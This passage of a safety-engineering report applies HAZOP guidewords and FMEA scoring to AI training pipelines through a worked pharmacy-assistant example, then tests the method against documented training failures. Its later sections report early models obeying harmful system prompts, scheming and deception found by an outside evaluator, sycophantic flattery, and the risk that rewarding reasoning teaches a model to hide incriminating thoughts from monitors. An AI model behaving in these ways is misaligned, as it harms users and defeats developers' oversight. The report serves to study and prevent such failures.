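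Narrow nodes may also fail to match what the stages do. Developers of large models often follow the main training run with midtraining, a shorter run on selected data, and then with a long-context stage, which teaches the model to handle long texts. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a midtraining run on long texts that taught the model part of what it would normally learn in the long-context stage. On a test of long-text ability, midtraining alone brought the model within about five points of one that had been through the long-context stage, for texts of up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). At 256,000 tokens it was 14 points behind. An analyst who listed long-text ability only under the long-context stage would have no reason to worry about it when the midtraining data changed.

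A workable rule is to end a node where one person hands over something that another person could inspect and refuse. AISI Japan does much the same by putting a gate at the end of each of its eight steps.

### Loops

Development rarely goes through the nodes once and in order, because test results feed back into training choices. Ettinger and colleagues ran each tuning stage of Olmo 3 several times with different settings, and they used quick tests of individual data sources to help choose the midtraining mix.

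The team should write down each return path as an output of the node it leaves, with an intent covering what goes back, to whom and how often. Ashmore and colleagues treat one return path this way. When a newly trained model falls short, the model-learning stage outputs a "performance deficit report" for the people who manage the data. In the medicines example, engineers choose between training runs using demonstrations held back for that purpose. The 2,000 evaluation prompts stay sealed until the company is ready to decide on release. If a model fails and the engineers learn which prompts it failed on, those prompts have become development data and the company needs new ones.

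Retraining after release is a larger loop, and each new version needs its own pass through the worksheet. *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), from a professional network called the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), requires teams to maintain its safety principles through every change and reuse of a system. It also describes a 2020 HAZOP in which the team had considered the detection and rejection of bad data, but not what would happen if the system kept rejecting data for a long time. A training pipeline can go wrong in the same way if, for example, a filter discards any question about a medicine that is missing from the company's list. This hardly matters in the first version, but by the fifth the training data may contain nothing about medicines introduced in the previous two years.

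### The eight nodes

After making these choices, the team can fill in its table. The fourth column lists the person who can say what the node should do.

| Node | Intent | Parameters | Owner | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data request | List the medicines, customers and types of question that the data must cover | Scope, amount, date, approval | Lead pharmacist | Compare the list with the stated use of the service |
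| Collection | Gather customers' questions and 40,000 answers written by pharmacists, each with a dated source | Completeness, fidelity, traceability, timeliness | Data manager | Count answers per medicine; look up a sample of sources |
| Labelling | Two pharmacists independently mark the safer and more useful answer in each of 30,000 pairs | Completeness, accuracy, consistency, history | Labelling manager | Count labels per pair; send disagreements to a third pharmacist |
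| Preprocessing and mixing | Remove personal details and duplicates, keep evaluation prompts out, and combine the data in the planned proportions | Integrity, format, amount, order | Data engineer | Search for overlap with the evaluation prompts; compare the mix with the plan |
| Supervised tuning | Train the approved base model to answer as the demonstrations do | Starting model, data version, settings, duration | Training engineer | Checksums; results on held-back demonstrations |
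| Reinforcement learning | Raise the model's score under a reward that expresses what users need | Reward, prompts, settings, duration | Training engineer | Compare the reward model with pharmacists on held-back pairs |
| Evaluation | Estimate from 2,000 unseen prompts how often the answers are safe and correct, and report to whoever decides on release | Content, independence, scoring, timing | Safety assessor from outside the training team | Access log for the prompts; second scoring of a sample |
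| Deployment and monitoring | Serve the approved version, and find and correct faults until withdrawal | Version, availability, reporting delay, feedback | Service manager | Checksum of the live model; regular review of real answers |

Two nodes have the same owner, which is common in small teams. The company keeps them separate because supervised tuning produces a complete model that someone can test before reinforcement learning starts.

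### Comparison with a current large language model

Few developers publish enough to allow a comparison, but one is possible for two fully open model families. Their stages correspond to the middle of the table as follows.

| Medicines example | Olmo 3 Think (2025) | Apertus 1.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, downloaded | Pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining on 100 billion, long-context training on 50 or 100 billion | Apertus 1.0, then further pretraining on about 2 or 4 trillion tokens of text, images and audio |
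| Supervised tuning | Supervised tuning | Supervised tuning, then a long-context round |
| Reinforcement learning from preference pairs | Preference tuning, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning, then preference tuning; the smaller model then gets "charter alignment" |

The first row covers the part of the pipeline that the pharmacy company cannot see, which is by far the largest. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, this part took about 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model.

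The last row shows that developers have no standard order for the tuning stages, so a team that wants to use BEFORE and AFTER has to write down its own intended order. Unlike in the example, both families train the language model directly on preference pairs, with a method called direct preference optimisation, and use no separate reward model at that stage. Much of their reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards, meaning that a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code. Few questions about medicines have answers that a program can check, so the pharmacy company has to rely on pharmacists' preferences. A team analysing Apertus itself would need more than eight nodes, including one for each type of reward.

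### Parameters for the data nodes

Many of the parameters in the first four rows come from the SCSC guidance. Version 4.0 lists 24 properties of data, and hazards usually arise from the loss of one of them. The previous edition, SCSC (2025), pairs each of its 23 properties with guidewords for a HAZOP. Six of these properties are particularly useful for the medicines example.

| Property | Meaning | SCSC guidewords | Requirement in the example |
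|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Nothing is missing | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, multiple, insufficient | Every medicine in the request has answers |
| Consistency | The data share one view of the world, such as units | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, multiple, too early, too late, loss of sequence | All doses use the same units |
| Timeliness | The data are as up to date as required | Loss, partial loss | Answers follow the current leaflet |
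| Traceability | The data link back to their source | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, multiple, too early, too late, loss of sequence | Each answer cites a source |
| Fidelity | The data match the real thing they represent | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, multiple, too early, too late | Questions resemble those that customers ask |
| Goldilocks | There is neither too much nor too little | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, too early, too late, too much, too little, spurious | Common medicines do not crowd out rare ones |

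These guidewords differ from the chemical industry's because the properties are all desirable. Flow can be too high or too low, but too much accuracy is not a problem, so most SCSC rows start with "loss". Some pairings, such as "multiple" with integrity, are hard to interpret, and a team can drop them as it would in any HAZOP.

Someone still has to turn the properties into an intent for the particular use. For example, "as up to date as required" depends on what the use requires, and SCSC acknowledges that data can be timely for one use and not for another. For medicines, the lead pharmacist might require the company to update its answers within a week of a safety warning.

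The 2025 edition also has an appendix on machine learning, which suggests considering all the properties for training data and avoiding any overlap between training and validation data. It warns that real-world data may contain no examples of rare, dangerous cases. Developers can add artificial examples, but this could make the model worse at ordinary cases. The mixing plan should therefore give a figure for rare drug interactions, so that analysts can use MORE and LESS to describe deviations from it. The appendix gives no help with choosing the figure, since the field has no agreed standard for how much data is enough.

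SCSC added the property Goldilocks and the guideword "insufficient" in the 2022 edition of its guidance. In 2026 it added the property "clarity", which covers data that exist but that people cannot find. A team should expect to add a few properties of its own. It will also need other parameters for the training nodes, where settings and rewards matter as much as data. According to the 2024 edition, most of the hazards identified for "very heavily data-driven systems" are societal, system-level or algorithmic, and SCSC considers those outside the guidance's scope.

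### Intents that nobody can fully check

Only some of the intents in the node table can be checked. A program can check "Every pair has two labels" by counting the labels and listing the pairs with fewer than two. Nobody can check "The reward expresses what users need", because no document sets out everything users need, and users might disagree with each other.

Ashmore and colleagues make a similar distinction for data sets. They treat completeness, balance and accuracy as matters of verification, which compares a product with its specification. Relevance is a matter of validation, because it depends on how the model should behave in the real world. A labelling rule can also look checkable until someone tries to apply it. In their example, a person walking astride a bicycle could be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Two labellers can each label such a picture, and the number of labels will be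 correct even though there is no agreed answer.

An uncheckable intent makes every deviation derived from it less useful. When the team applies PART OF to the labelling rule, the deviation is "some pairs have only one label", which somebody can find and correct. Applying the same guideword to the reward gives "the reward expresses only some of what users need", which is probably true of every reward and doesn't identify the missing part. The team can't tell when this deviation has occurred, so it can't estimate how likely it is or show that a safeguard prevents it.

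The usual solution is to substitute something measurable. The company might require the reward model to agree with pharmacists on at least 90% of held-back pairs. This test is useful, but it changes the intent from meeting users' needs to predicting pharmacists' choices. Suppose the pharmacists worked quickly and tended to prefer fluent answers, even when these left out a warning. The reward model would learn the same preference and pass the test, and the worksheet would show no deviation.

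Publishing the intent helps somewhat. Xu and colleagues release the charter that guides the alignment of Apertus, so outsiders can read the principles and object to them. Somebody still has to judge whether an answer satisfies a principle, and careful readers may disagree.

The team should therefore write both the real intent and its measurable substitute in the worksheet, and mark the real intent as uncheckable. A later reader will then know that a closed row means only that the substitute held. In the medicines example, the reinforcement-learning node needs this mark, as do the words "safer and more useful" under labelling and "safe and correct" under evaluation. If the same pharmacists provide the labels and score the evaluation, all three nodes depend on one idea of a good answer, and a mistake in that idea will not show up as a disagreement between the nodes.

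## Applying the guidewords: a worked example from data request to deployment

The team now has to cut the 352 pairings for the medicines assistant to a list worth discussing. It has to agree on what the guidewords mean for data and training runs before it can decide which pairings to drop.

### Reading the guidewords

| Guideword | In data | In training, testing or release |
|---|---|---|
| NO | A file, label or source is missing | A step or a check does not happen |
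| MORE | Too many examples of one kind | Too many passes over the data |
| LESS | Too few examples, or less accurate ones | Training stops short, or a test has too few cases |
| AS WELL AS | Unwanted material comes in with the wanted | The reward also favours something nobody asked for |
| PART OF | One ingredient of a mixture is missing | Only some of the approved settings carry over |
| REVERSE | "Better" and "worse" change places | Training pushes the model away from the goal |
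| OTHER THAN | The wrong file, or answers to a different question | The wrong model, reward or marking standard |
| EARLY | A list closes before the facts settle | The model goes live before the test results arrive |
| LATE | The facts change after someone records them | A correction reaches customers weeks after the fault |
| BEFORE | A check comes before the last data arrive | A run starts before the previous stage passes its test |
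| AFTER | Cleaning follows a step that needed clean data | Someone changes a setting after the run has started |

LESS and PART OF are easy to confuse. Suppose 6,000 of the 40,000 planned demonstrations concern drug interactions. LESS would describe a set of 30,000 demonstrations with the same proportion on interactions, while PART OF would describe a set of 34,000 with none. The set of 34,000 is probably more dangerous, yet it would do better on a check that only counts demonstrations.

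### Dropping pairings

The team goes through the pairings one node at a time and records a decision for each. Its record for the reinforcement-learning node might look like this.

| Guideword | Reward | Prompts | Settings | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO | Keep | Run stops | Keep | Run stops |
| MORE | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| LESS | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| AS WELL AS | Keep | Keep | No meaning | No meaning |
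| PART OF | Keep | Keep | Keep | Same as LESS |
| REVERSE | Keep | No meaning | No meaning | No meaning |
| OTHER THAN | Keep | Keep | Keep | Same as MORE or LESS |
| EARLY | Same as BEFORE | No meaning | No meaning | Same as LESS |
| LATE | Keep | Keep | No meaning | Same as MORE |
| BEFORE | Keep | No meaning | No meaning | Keep |
| AFTER | Keep | No meaning | Keep | No meaning |

The team keeps 25 of the 44 pairings. It drops twelve because nobody can think of a meaning for them, five because they repeat another pairing, and two because they would stop the run at once and everyone would notice.

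Writing down why the team ruled out a pairing takes a few seconds and helps when the pipeline changes. For example, REVERSE has no meaning for prompts that come in random order. If the engineers later decide to train on easy questions first and hard ones last, somebody could get the order backwards, and the team should reopen the pairing. If the cell were blank, nobody would know whether the team had ever considered the pairing.

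If the team kept 25 pairings for every node, it would have 200 to discuss. That is more than the roughly 130 estimated from Crawley's drilling matrix, but reinforcement learning has more pairings than most nodes, and the team will probably keep fewer for parameters such as "approval" and "availability". At five minutes each, 130 pairings would take about 11 hours and 200 about 17.

### The worksheet

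Some rows, such as REVERSE applied to the reward, need much discussion before they fit on one line. The labelling tool exports each preference pair as two columns, with the better answer first. If, after a software update, it exports 1,500 of the 30,000 pairs in the opposite order, the reward model learns from those pairs to score the worse answer higher.

The existing check requires the reward model to agree with pharmacists on at least 90% of held-back pairs. If the swapped pairs are spread over all subjects, the reward model learns mainly from the 95% that are correct. It then disagrees with the swapped pairs in the held-back set and scores just under 90% instead of 94%, so the check narrowly detects the fault. But if the swapped batch contains every pair about blood thinners, the reward model learns the wrong preference for that subject. The held-back pairs contain the same error, so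 the check does not detect it. The team therefore asks for 50 extra pairs, a few for each subject, that never pass through the labelling tool.

Here are sixteen of the rows, with at least one for each node.

| No. | Node | Deviation | Cause | Effect on the model | Existing check | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data request | PART OF scope: no questions about children | The lead pharmacist worked from a list of adult products | Gives adult doses for children | Compare the request with the stated use | Add age groups to the request |
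| 2 | Data request | EARLY date: the list of medicines closes three months before tuning | A fixed planning calendar | Knows little about newer medicines | None | Reopen the list shortly before tuning |
| 3 | Collection | LATE timeliness: medical guidance changes after a pharmacist writes an answer | A new safety warning | Repeats the old advice | Dated source for each answer | Match sources against new warnings every week and rewrite affected answers |
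| 4 | Collection | OTHER THAN fidelity: staff write the questions instead of customers | Too few customers give permission | Misreads vague or misspelt questions | None | Compare with questions asked at the counter |
| 5 | Labelling | LESS accuracy: pharmacists prefer fluent answers that omit warnings | A quota of 400 pairs a day | Leaves out warnings | Second pharmacist; audit of 300 labels | Lower the quota and audit labels from the end of shifts |
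| 6 | Labelling | NO history: nobody can tell who labelled a pair | The tool saves only the final choice | None directly | None | Save the labeller's code and the date |
| 7 | Preprocessing and mixing | PART OF amount: the mixture lacks the drug-interaction answers | Someone renamed a file, and the script skips missing files | May call a dangerous combination safe | Compare the mix with the plan | Make the script stop when a file is missing |
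| 8 | Preprocessing and mixing | AS WELL AS integrity: 60 evaluation prompts are also in the training data | Staff pasted them into the question bank | Does too well on those prompts | Search for exact overlap | Search for paraphrases too; replace the 60 prompts |
| 9 | Preprocessing and mixing | BEFORE order: the overlap search comes before the last file arrives | Late delivery | Does too well on any prompts in that file | None | Repeat the search on the final data |
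| 10 | Supervised tuning | OTHER THAN starting model: an unapproved version of the base model | An engineer downloads the newest version | Unclear | Checksum | Block the run if the checksum differs |
| 11 | Supervised tuning | MORE duration: too many passes over the demonstrations | An engineer aims for the lowest training loss | Recites stored answers to questions they do not fit | Results on held-back demonstrations | Stop when those results get worse |
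| 12 | Reinforcement learning | REVERSE reward: worse answers score higher on one subject | The labelling tool swaps two columns | Prefers unsafe answers on that subject | Agreement on held-back pairs | Add 50 pairs made outside the tool |
| 13 | Reinforcement learning | AFTER settings: someone changes a setting after the run starts | An attempt to rescue an unstable run | Unclear | Run log | Test the copies saved before and after the change |
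| 14 | Evaluation | LESS content: only 12 of the 2,000 prompts concern children | The assessor used the data request as a guide | None | None | Write 200 more prompts about children |
| 15 | Evaluation | OTHER THAN scoring: assessors mark answers against an old leaflet | An old copy on a shared drive | None | Second scoring of a sample | Give assessors a link to the current leaflet |
| 16 | Deployment and monitoring | NO feedback: complaints never reach the data manager | Customers complain in the shop | None until retraining, which repeats the fault | Regular review of real answers | Send shop complaints to the data manager |

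The deviations in rows 6, 14, 15 and 16 make the current model's faults harder to find or correct, but do not change the model itself. A team that takes the heading "effect on the model" too literally may leave such rows out.

### What the checks can see

The value of a check in the sixth column depends on its chance of finding the problem, which the team can calculate for a random audit. If a fraction *p* of the items are wrong and someone examines *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 1% of labels wrong, an audit of 300 has a 95% chance of finding an error. A clean audit is therefore decent evidence that fewer than about 1% of the labels are wrong, but in a set of 30,000 that could still mean nearly 300 wrong labels.

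The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every error they read. The company can test this by planting errors. If auditors find 14 of 20, their estimated success rate is 70%, and the audit's chance of catching at least one error falls to 88%. With only 20 planted errors, the auditors' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

Rare errors are much harder to find. Suppose 40 of the 40,000 demonstrations contain harmful advice and a pharmacist reads 500 at random. Each harmful answer has a 98.75% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of missing all 40 is 0.9875^40, or about 60%. The audit therefore has only about a 40% chance of finding any. To raise this to 95%, the pharmacist would have to read about 2,900 answers, and would still find only about three of the 40 on average.

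| Check | Assumed fault | Chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 300 of 30,000 labels | 1% are wrong | 95% |
| The same audit, by readers who notice 70% of errors | 1% are wrong | 88% |
| 500 of 40,000 demonstrations | 40 are harmful | 40% |
| 2,900 of 40,000 demonstrations | 40 are harmful | 95% |
| 20 of the 200 demonstrations about one medicine | The same 40, all about that medicine | 99% |
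| 12 evaluation prompts about children | The model gets 10% of such questions wrong | 72% |

The fifth line shows the benefit of targeting the sample. Suppose all 40 harmful answers concern methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients take once a week and that can kill them if they take it daily. Reading 20 answers about methotrexate is then a far better way to find them than reading 500 at random. Analysts can use the guidewords to choose where to take such samples. For example, row 3 points to medicines whose guidance has recently changed.

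Having two pharmacists label each pair also helps, provided that they make different mistakes. If each independently mislabels 5% of the 30,000 pairs, they disagree on about 2,850, which go to a third pharmacist, and agree on the wrong label for only about 75. If both learned the same outdated rule, they agree on every pair the rule gets wrong, and none of those pairs go to the third pharmacist.

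### Scoring the rows

To rank the rows, the team can score each one from 1 to 10 on the three scales used in FMEA. Severity is how bad the effect would be, occurrence is how often the cause arises, and detection is how hard the failure is to notice. Teams traditionally multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, as Schmitt and colleagues do in their 2025 template.

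Suppose the team gives the reversed reward in row 12 a severity of 9, an occurrence of 3 and a detection score of 8, for a product of 216. The misread questions in row 4 get 5, 6 and 7, for a product of 210. These products make the two rows look about equally important, although the reversed reward could kill a customer and the misread questions mostly waste people's time. If someone persuaded the team to lower row 12's detection score from 8 to 7, its product would fall to 189 and it would rank below row 4.

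Quality Digest (2020) gives a starker pair, 10 × 8 × 3 and 3 × 8 × 10. Both equal 240, but the first failure can be fatal and the second is a minor annoyance. The scores only give an order, so an 8 is not twice as bad as a 4, and multiplying them has no clear meaning. The older rules reduced this problem by requiring attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its scores.

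The car industry has since replaced the product of the three scores with Action Priority, set out in a handbook by the Automotive Industry Action Group and its German counterpart, the VDA (AIAG, 2019). A team looks up its three scores in a table and gets a rating of High, Medium or Low. The table gives the most weight to severity and the least to detection. A High rating requires the team to act or justify in writing why the current controls are enough. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) condenses the table into a single grid, in which row 12 is High and row 4 is Medium.

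Practice still varies. SAE International (2021) introduced Action Priority into its J1739 standard, which lets teams use either system, according to Barsalou. *Investigating the Effect of Hospital Infection Control Informatization* used both together, with the conventional threshold that staff must act when the product exceeds 125. SAE International's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026) also covers quantitative analysis based on calculated or estimated failure rates.

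Barsalou compared the systems on 10,000 simulated combinations of scores. Of these, 5,141 had a product of 100 or more, the threshold for action, while Action Priority rated 3,199 as High. The product was below 100 for 249 of the High combinations. The simulated scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, which real scores seldom are, so the exact reduction in combinations needing action means little.

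*Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026) compares Action Priority with the traditional method using real scores. Nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario scored 63 possible failures in radiotherapy. The traditional method selected the 30 failures that had either a product of scores in the top quarter or a severity of at least 8. Action Priority selected seven of those 30. The shorter list is easier to act on, but it leaves out a collision with a patient, which had a severity of 9.

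Action Priority selected eight failures using the average scores and 38 using the highest score that anyone gave, which is hard to reconcile with Rangel and colleagues' description of it as less affected by differences in scoring. With the same change, the traditional list grew only from 24 to 30, partly because it always includes the top quarter. The physicists disagreed most about detection, even after discussion. The audit arithmetic can help with this, because a team that has calculated a 60% chance of missing every harmful demonstration has less room to disagree about the detection score.

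Occurrence is harder to score in a training pipeline. In *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy*, Kornek and Bert (2024) describe an occurrence scale at their German hospital department that runs from "virtually never" to "many times a day". Few companies train models often enough to use such a scale, and a company that has never seen a reversed reward may well give it a 1. In the Action Priority table, any failure with an occurrence of 1 is rated Low, however severe or hard to detect it is. Kornek and Bert note that the table fits the handbook's own rating scales and that anyone using different ones should review it first.

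A team can also do without scores. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists causes, warning signals and controls for each type of failure but gives no numbers. This avoids false precision but leaves the team to decide what to fix first. A reasonable compromise is to use Action Priority for a first sort, never score occurrence as 1 just because the failure has not happened yet, and review every row with a severity of 9 or 10 by hand.

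### When the effect is a guess

Severity has another problem, because it depends on the effect column. In row 7, anyone can confirm that the drug-interaction answers are missing by listing the files, but predicting what the tuned model will do without them is much harder. The base model has probably read about drug interactions and may still answer well. But tuning on 34,000 answers that seldom warn against a combination could teach it to reassure customers when it should not. "May call a dangerous combination safe" is a reasonable concern, but the worksheet makes it look as certain as the missing file.

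A guess about an effect can decide a row's priority. With an occurrence score of 3 and a detection score of 8, the priority is Low if severity is 5, Medium if severity is 8 and High if severity is 9. The team should therefore record its basis for each effect.

| Mark | Meaning | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | Someone has compared results with and without the deviation in this pipeline | 8, 11 |
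| Argued | Someone can explain how the deviation would cause the effect, but nobody has tested it here | 1–5, 7, 9, 12 |
| Unknown | Nobody has a convincing account of the effect | 10, 13 |

For row 11, the engineers have results on held-back demonstrations after each pass. For row 8, they can compare the prompts that leaked with those that did not. Suppose the model answers 57 of the 60 leaked prompts well, or 95%, and 1,552 of the other 1,940, or 80%. The overall score is 80.45%, so the leak has added less than half a percentage point. If 600 prompts had leaked with the same success rates, the score would have been 84.5%. This comparison could overstate the leak's effect, because staff may have pasted in common questions that the model would have found easy anyway. It also doesn't measure how well the model answers customers.

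*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) has a similar rule for sorting recorded incidents into failure modes. Confidence in each failure mode should depend on the strength of its evidence, not on how well-formed it sounds. The paper's instructions also exclude any failure mode that the record does not support. A guideword team can't do the same, because most of its rows describe things that have not happened yet. It should keep an unsupported row, mark it "unknown" and base its severity on the worst effect that anyone in the room finds credible.

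Entries in the other columns can also be marked as measured or argued. The auditors' 70% success rate is measured, because someone planted errors and counted how many they caught. The belief that a second pharmacist will catch a tired colleague's mistakes is only argued until someone tests it. A cause, such as a late delivery, is measured if the records show that it has happened. To measure an effect that has only been argued, the company usually has to train one model with the deviation and another without it.

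### Deviations that combine

The worksheet treats each deviation separately, so it can miss failures that need several events at once. Barsalou lists this among the weaknesses of FMEA. Sixteen rows make 120 pairs and 130 rows make 8,385, so the team cannot discuss them all. The team can instead look for pairs in which one deviation hides the other.

Rows 3 and 15 are such a pair. The model repeats advice that has since changed, and the assessors mark it as correct because they use the same outdated leaflet. Rows 1 and 14 share a cause, because the data request leaves out children and the assessor who used it as a guide wrote hardly any prompts about them. Row 9 makes the check in row 8 ineffective, since an overlap search cannot find prompts in a file that has not arrived.

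To find these pairs, analysts can go down the column of existing checks and ask which other row would make each one fail. Checks that rely on the same document or person deserve the most suspicion. Two checks that each miss an error one time in ten will both miss it one time in a hundred if they are independent, but may both miss it one time in ten if they rely on the same leaflet.

### Common faults in worksheets

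Copied rows are the easiest fault to spot. Two labelling rows by Qi and colleagues, for example, differ only in the deviation and the cause. In the ML FMEA paper, late data requests and late data collection share almost the same description and remedy. For delays in importing data, the remedy is a check of integrity, accuracy and completeness, but a complete and accurate file can pass that check even if it is six months old. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns* provides a useful test for whether repeated entries belong together, which is whether the same concrete mitigation would detect or prevent them. Rows 2 and 3 both concern outdated information, but they stay separate because reopening the list of medicines would not detect or prevent an answer that a new warning has made out of date.

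Starting from an old worksheet saves time, but Barsalou advises teams to adapt the ratings rather than copy them. Reusing earlier entries can also cause problems when software drafts the analysis. In *An Intelligent Framework for Implementing AIAG–VDA FMEA and Action Priority (AP) Assessment*, Oancea, Ionescu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to draft FMEA reports for a laser-cutting process and accept only answers based on failures that experts have already entered. This excludes invented failures, but also real ones that the experts missed.

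Another fault is a cause that restates the effect, such as "poor-quality labels" leading to "poor predictions". Barsalou points out that the same event can be a cause or an effect, depending on where in the chain the team is looking. One entry in the ML FMEA paper's cause column reads "Inadequate feature engineering can lead to suboptimal model performance", which combines a cause and an effect without explaining either. A proper cause comes before the deviation and is something that somebody could change, such as the quota of 400 pairs a day in row 5.

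If the entry in the action column is "retrain the model", the team also has to record what will change first, because retraining on the same faulty data will probably bring the fault back. Pan and colleagues treat retraining as a repair that produces a new model, so engineers must repeat the affected tests because evidence from the previous version may no longer hold. For row 3, a complete action would be to rewrite the answers affected by the warning, retrain, test the model on new questions about that medicine, and then repeat the full evaluation with prompts that the engineers have not seen. This could take weeks, so the row should also include a step the service manager can take the same day, such as sending every question about the medicine to a pharmacist.

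## Checking the method against recorded training failures

The pharmacy company's worksheet contains invented faults, so it cannot show whether guidewords find the faults that really occur. Some AI developers have described mistakes in their own training pipelines, which allows a rough check. For each mistake, one can ask whether a worksheet would have included it beforehand, whether a team could have predicted its effect on the model, and whether a check on the process or a test of the model revealed it.

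### Faults that resemble rows in the worksheet

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in training a language model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People picked the happiest of four continuations, a reward model learned from their choices, and reinforcement learning raised the language model's score. A penalty kept its writing close to the original model's. Then a rewrite of the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The node is reinforcement learning, the parameter is the reward and the guideword is REVERSE.

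A team that had considered this deviation in advance would probably have expected the model to produce nonsense. Let *r* be the score, *K* the distance between the tuned model's writing and the original model's, and β the weight of the penalty. Training should maximise *r* − β*K*. Reversing the sign of the whole expression gives −*r* + β*K*, which rewards text for being unlike ordinary language, and the resulting gibberish would be easy to notice. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The reported result fits an objective of −*r* − β*K*, which favours the worst-scoring text that still reads naturally. Because the instructions told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent.

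The guideword would therefore have led the team to identify the deviation but predict the wrong effect. A row whose predicted effect is obvious gibberish gets a reassuring detection score, and the team may drop it. The pharmacy team also marked REVERSE as having no meaning for settings. If it had counted the penalty as a setting, it would have excluded from the analysis the half of the bug that did the most damage.

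The researchers were asleep during the run, and nobody noticed the problem until training had finished. They suggest a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, so that a labeller who sees such text can stop the training. A process check could have caught the problem even sooner. For example, an engineer could pass one cheerful and one gloomy passage through the training code and see which gets the higher reward. The 50 extra pairs in row 12 might not be enough, because they test the reward model, which can be right even if the code that passes on its score is wrong.

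The closest match to a worksheet row is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), which describes early versions of the model that obeyed harmful system prompts, the instructions a developer places at the start of each conversation. One version, told to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, searched for weapons-grade nuclear material when a user asked for it. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. This omission is a case of PART OF at the mixing node, as in row 7, where a renamed file removes the drug-interaction answers. A script that compares the planned datasets with the loaded ones would catch such an omission if the plan lists the missing dataset.

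A model with no practice at refusing harmful system prompts will probably obey some of them, so the direction of the effect was fairly predictable, but its size was not. Anthropic does not think the omission was the sole cause, and correcting the behaviour took several different changes to the fine-tuning. A team that restored the file and closed the row could still have had an unsafe model. Tests of the model gave a better picture of the problem. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so much scheming and deception in an early version that it advised against deploying that version, and Anthropic attributes most of that result to the model's obedience to harmful system prompts.

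The system card also reports that about 150,000 transcripts from an earlier experiment got into the pretraining data without the instructions that explained their fictional setting. An early version of the model sometimes treated the fiction as fact and mentioned Jones Foods, the experiment's invented chicken company. Further training largely removed this behaviour. The guideword AS WELL AS, applied at the collection node, covers the unwanted data, but no team could have used it to predict that the model would mention a chicken company. The fault also affected the evaluation node, because Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment.

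The 2019 paper also reports a less dramatic fault that resembles row 5, in which hurried pharmacists prefer fluent answers. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. The models trained on the most labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time for the posts and 98% for the articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that the labellers mainly checked for copying, which is quick to do. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of the Reddit data. They agreed with each other on the best of four summaries 61% of the time, but with the labellers only 38% of the time. Random choices would agree 25% of the time.

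Labellers also judged the finished models, so the evaluation had the same fault as the labels. In 96% of cases they preferred the model's summary of a Reddit post to the one a person had written.

### Rewards with something extra

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

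The guideword AS WELL AS fits, because the reward also favoured something nobody had asked for. This may have been the easiest to predict of the effects described here. A team that asked what else a thumbs-up might reward could well have answered "agreeing with the user", and OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time. The combined effect of the changes would have been harder to foresee from separate rows of the analysis.

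A second gap at the evaluation node was that OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy. The new version did well on the standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, as people often like flattery. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

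This may not count as a deviation. OpenAI added the reward on purpose, and nothing in its account suggests that the training failed to run as planned. The model did depart from the written intent in OpenAI's published guidelines, which discouraged sycophancy, but no single stage of the pipeline clearly departed from a written intent.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less harmful case with the same ambiguity. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT also favoured metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of the uses of "goblin".

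The habit then spread to answers without that personality. Many examples also turned up in the supervised-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI describes how a model's own answers can carry a habit into such data. OpenAI found the cause some months after it first noticed the pattern, when GPT-5.5 was already in training. A team that treats the reuse of model answers as a return path, with its own intent and check, has a chance of stopping the spread even if it doesn't anticipate goblins in particular.

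Another unwanted addition may be more serious, although nobody has established its effect. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. If the reward depends on how the reasoning looks, a model can learn to leave out the incriminating parts. Anthropic's risk update for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports that a technical error gave the reward code access to this reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected episodes involved computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

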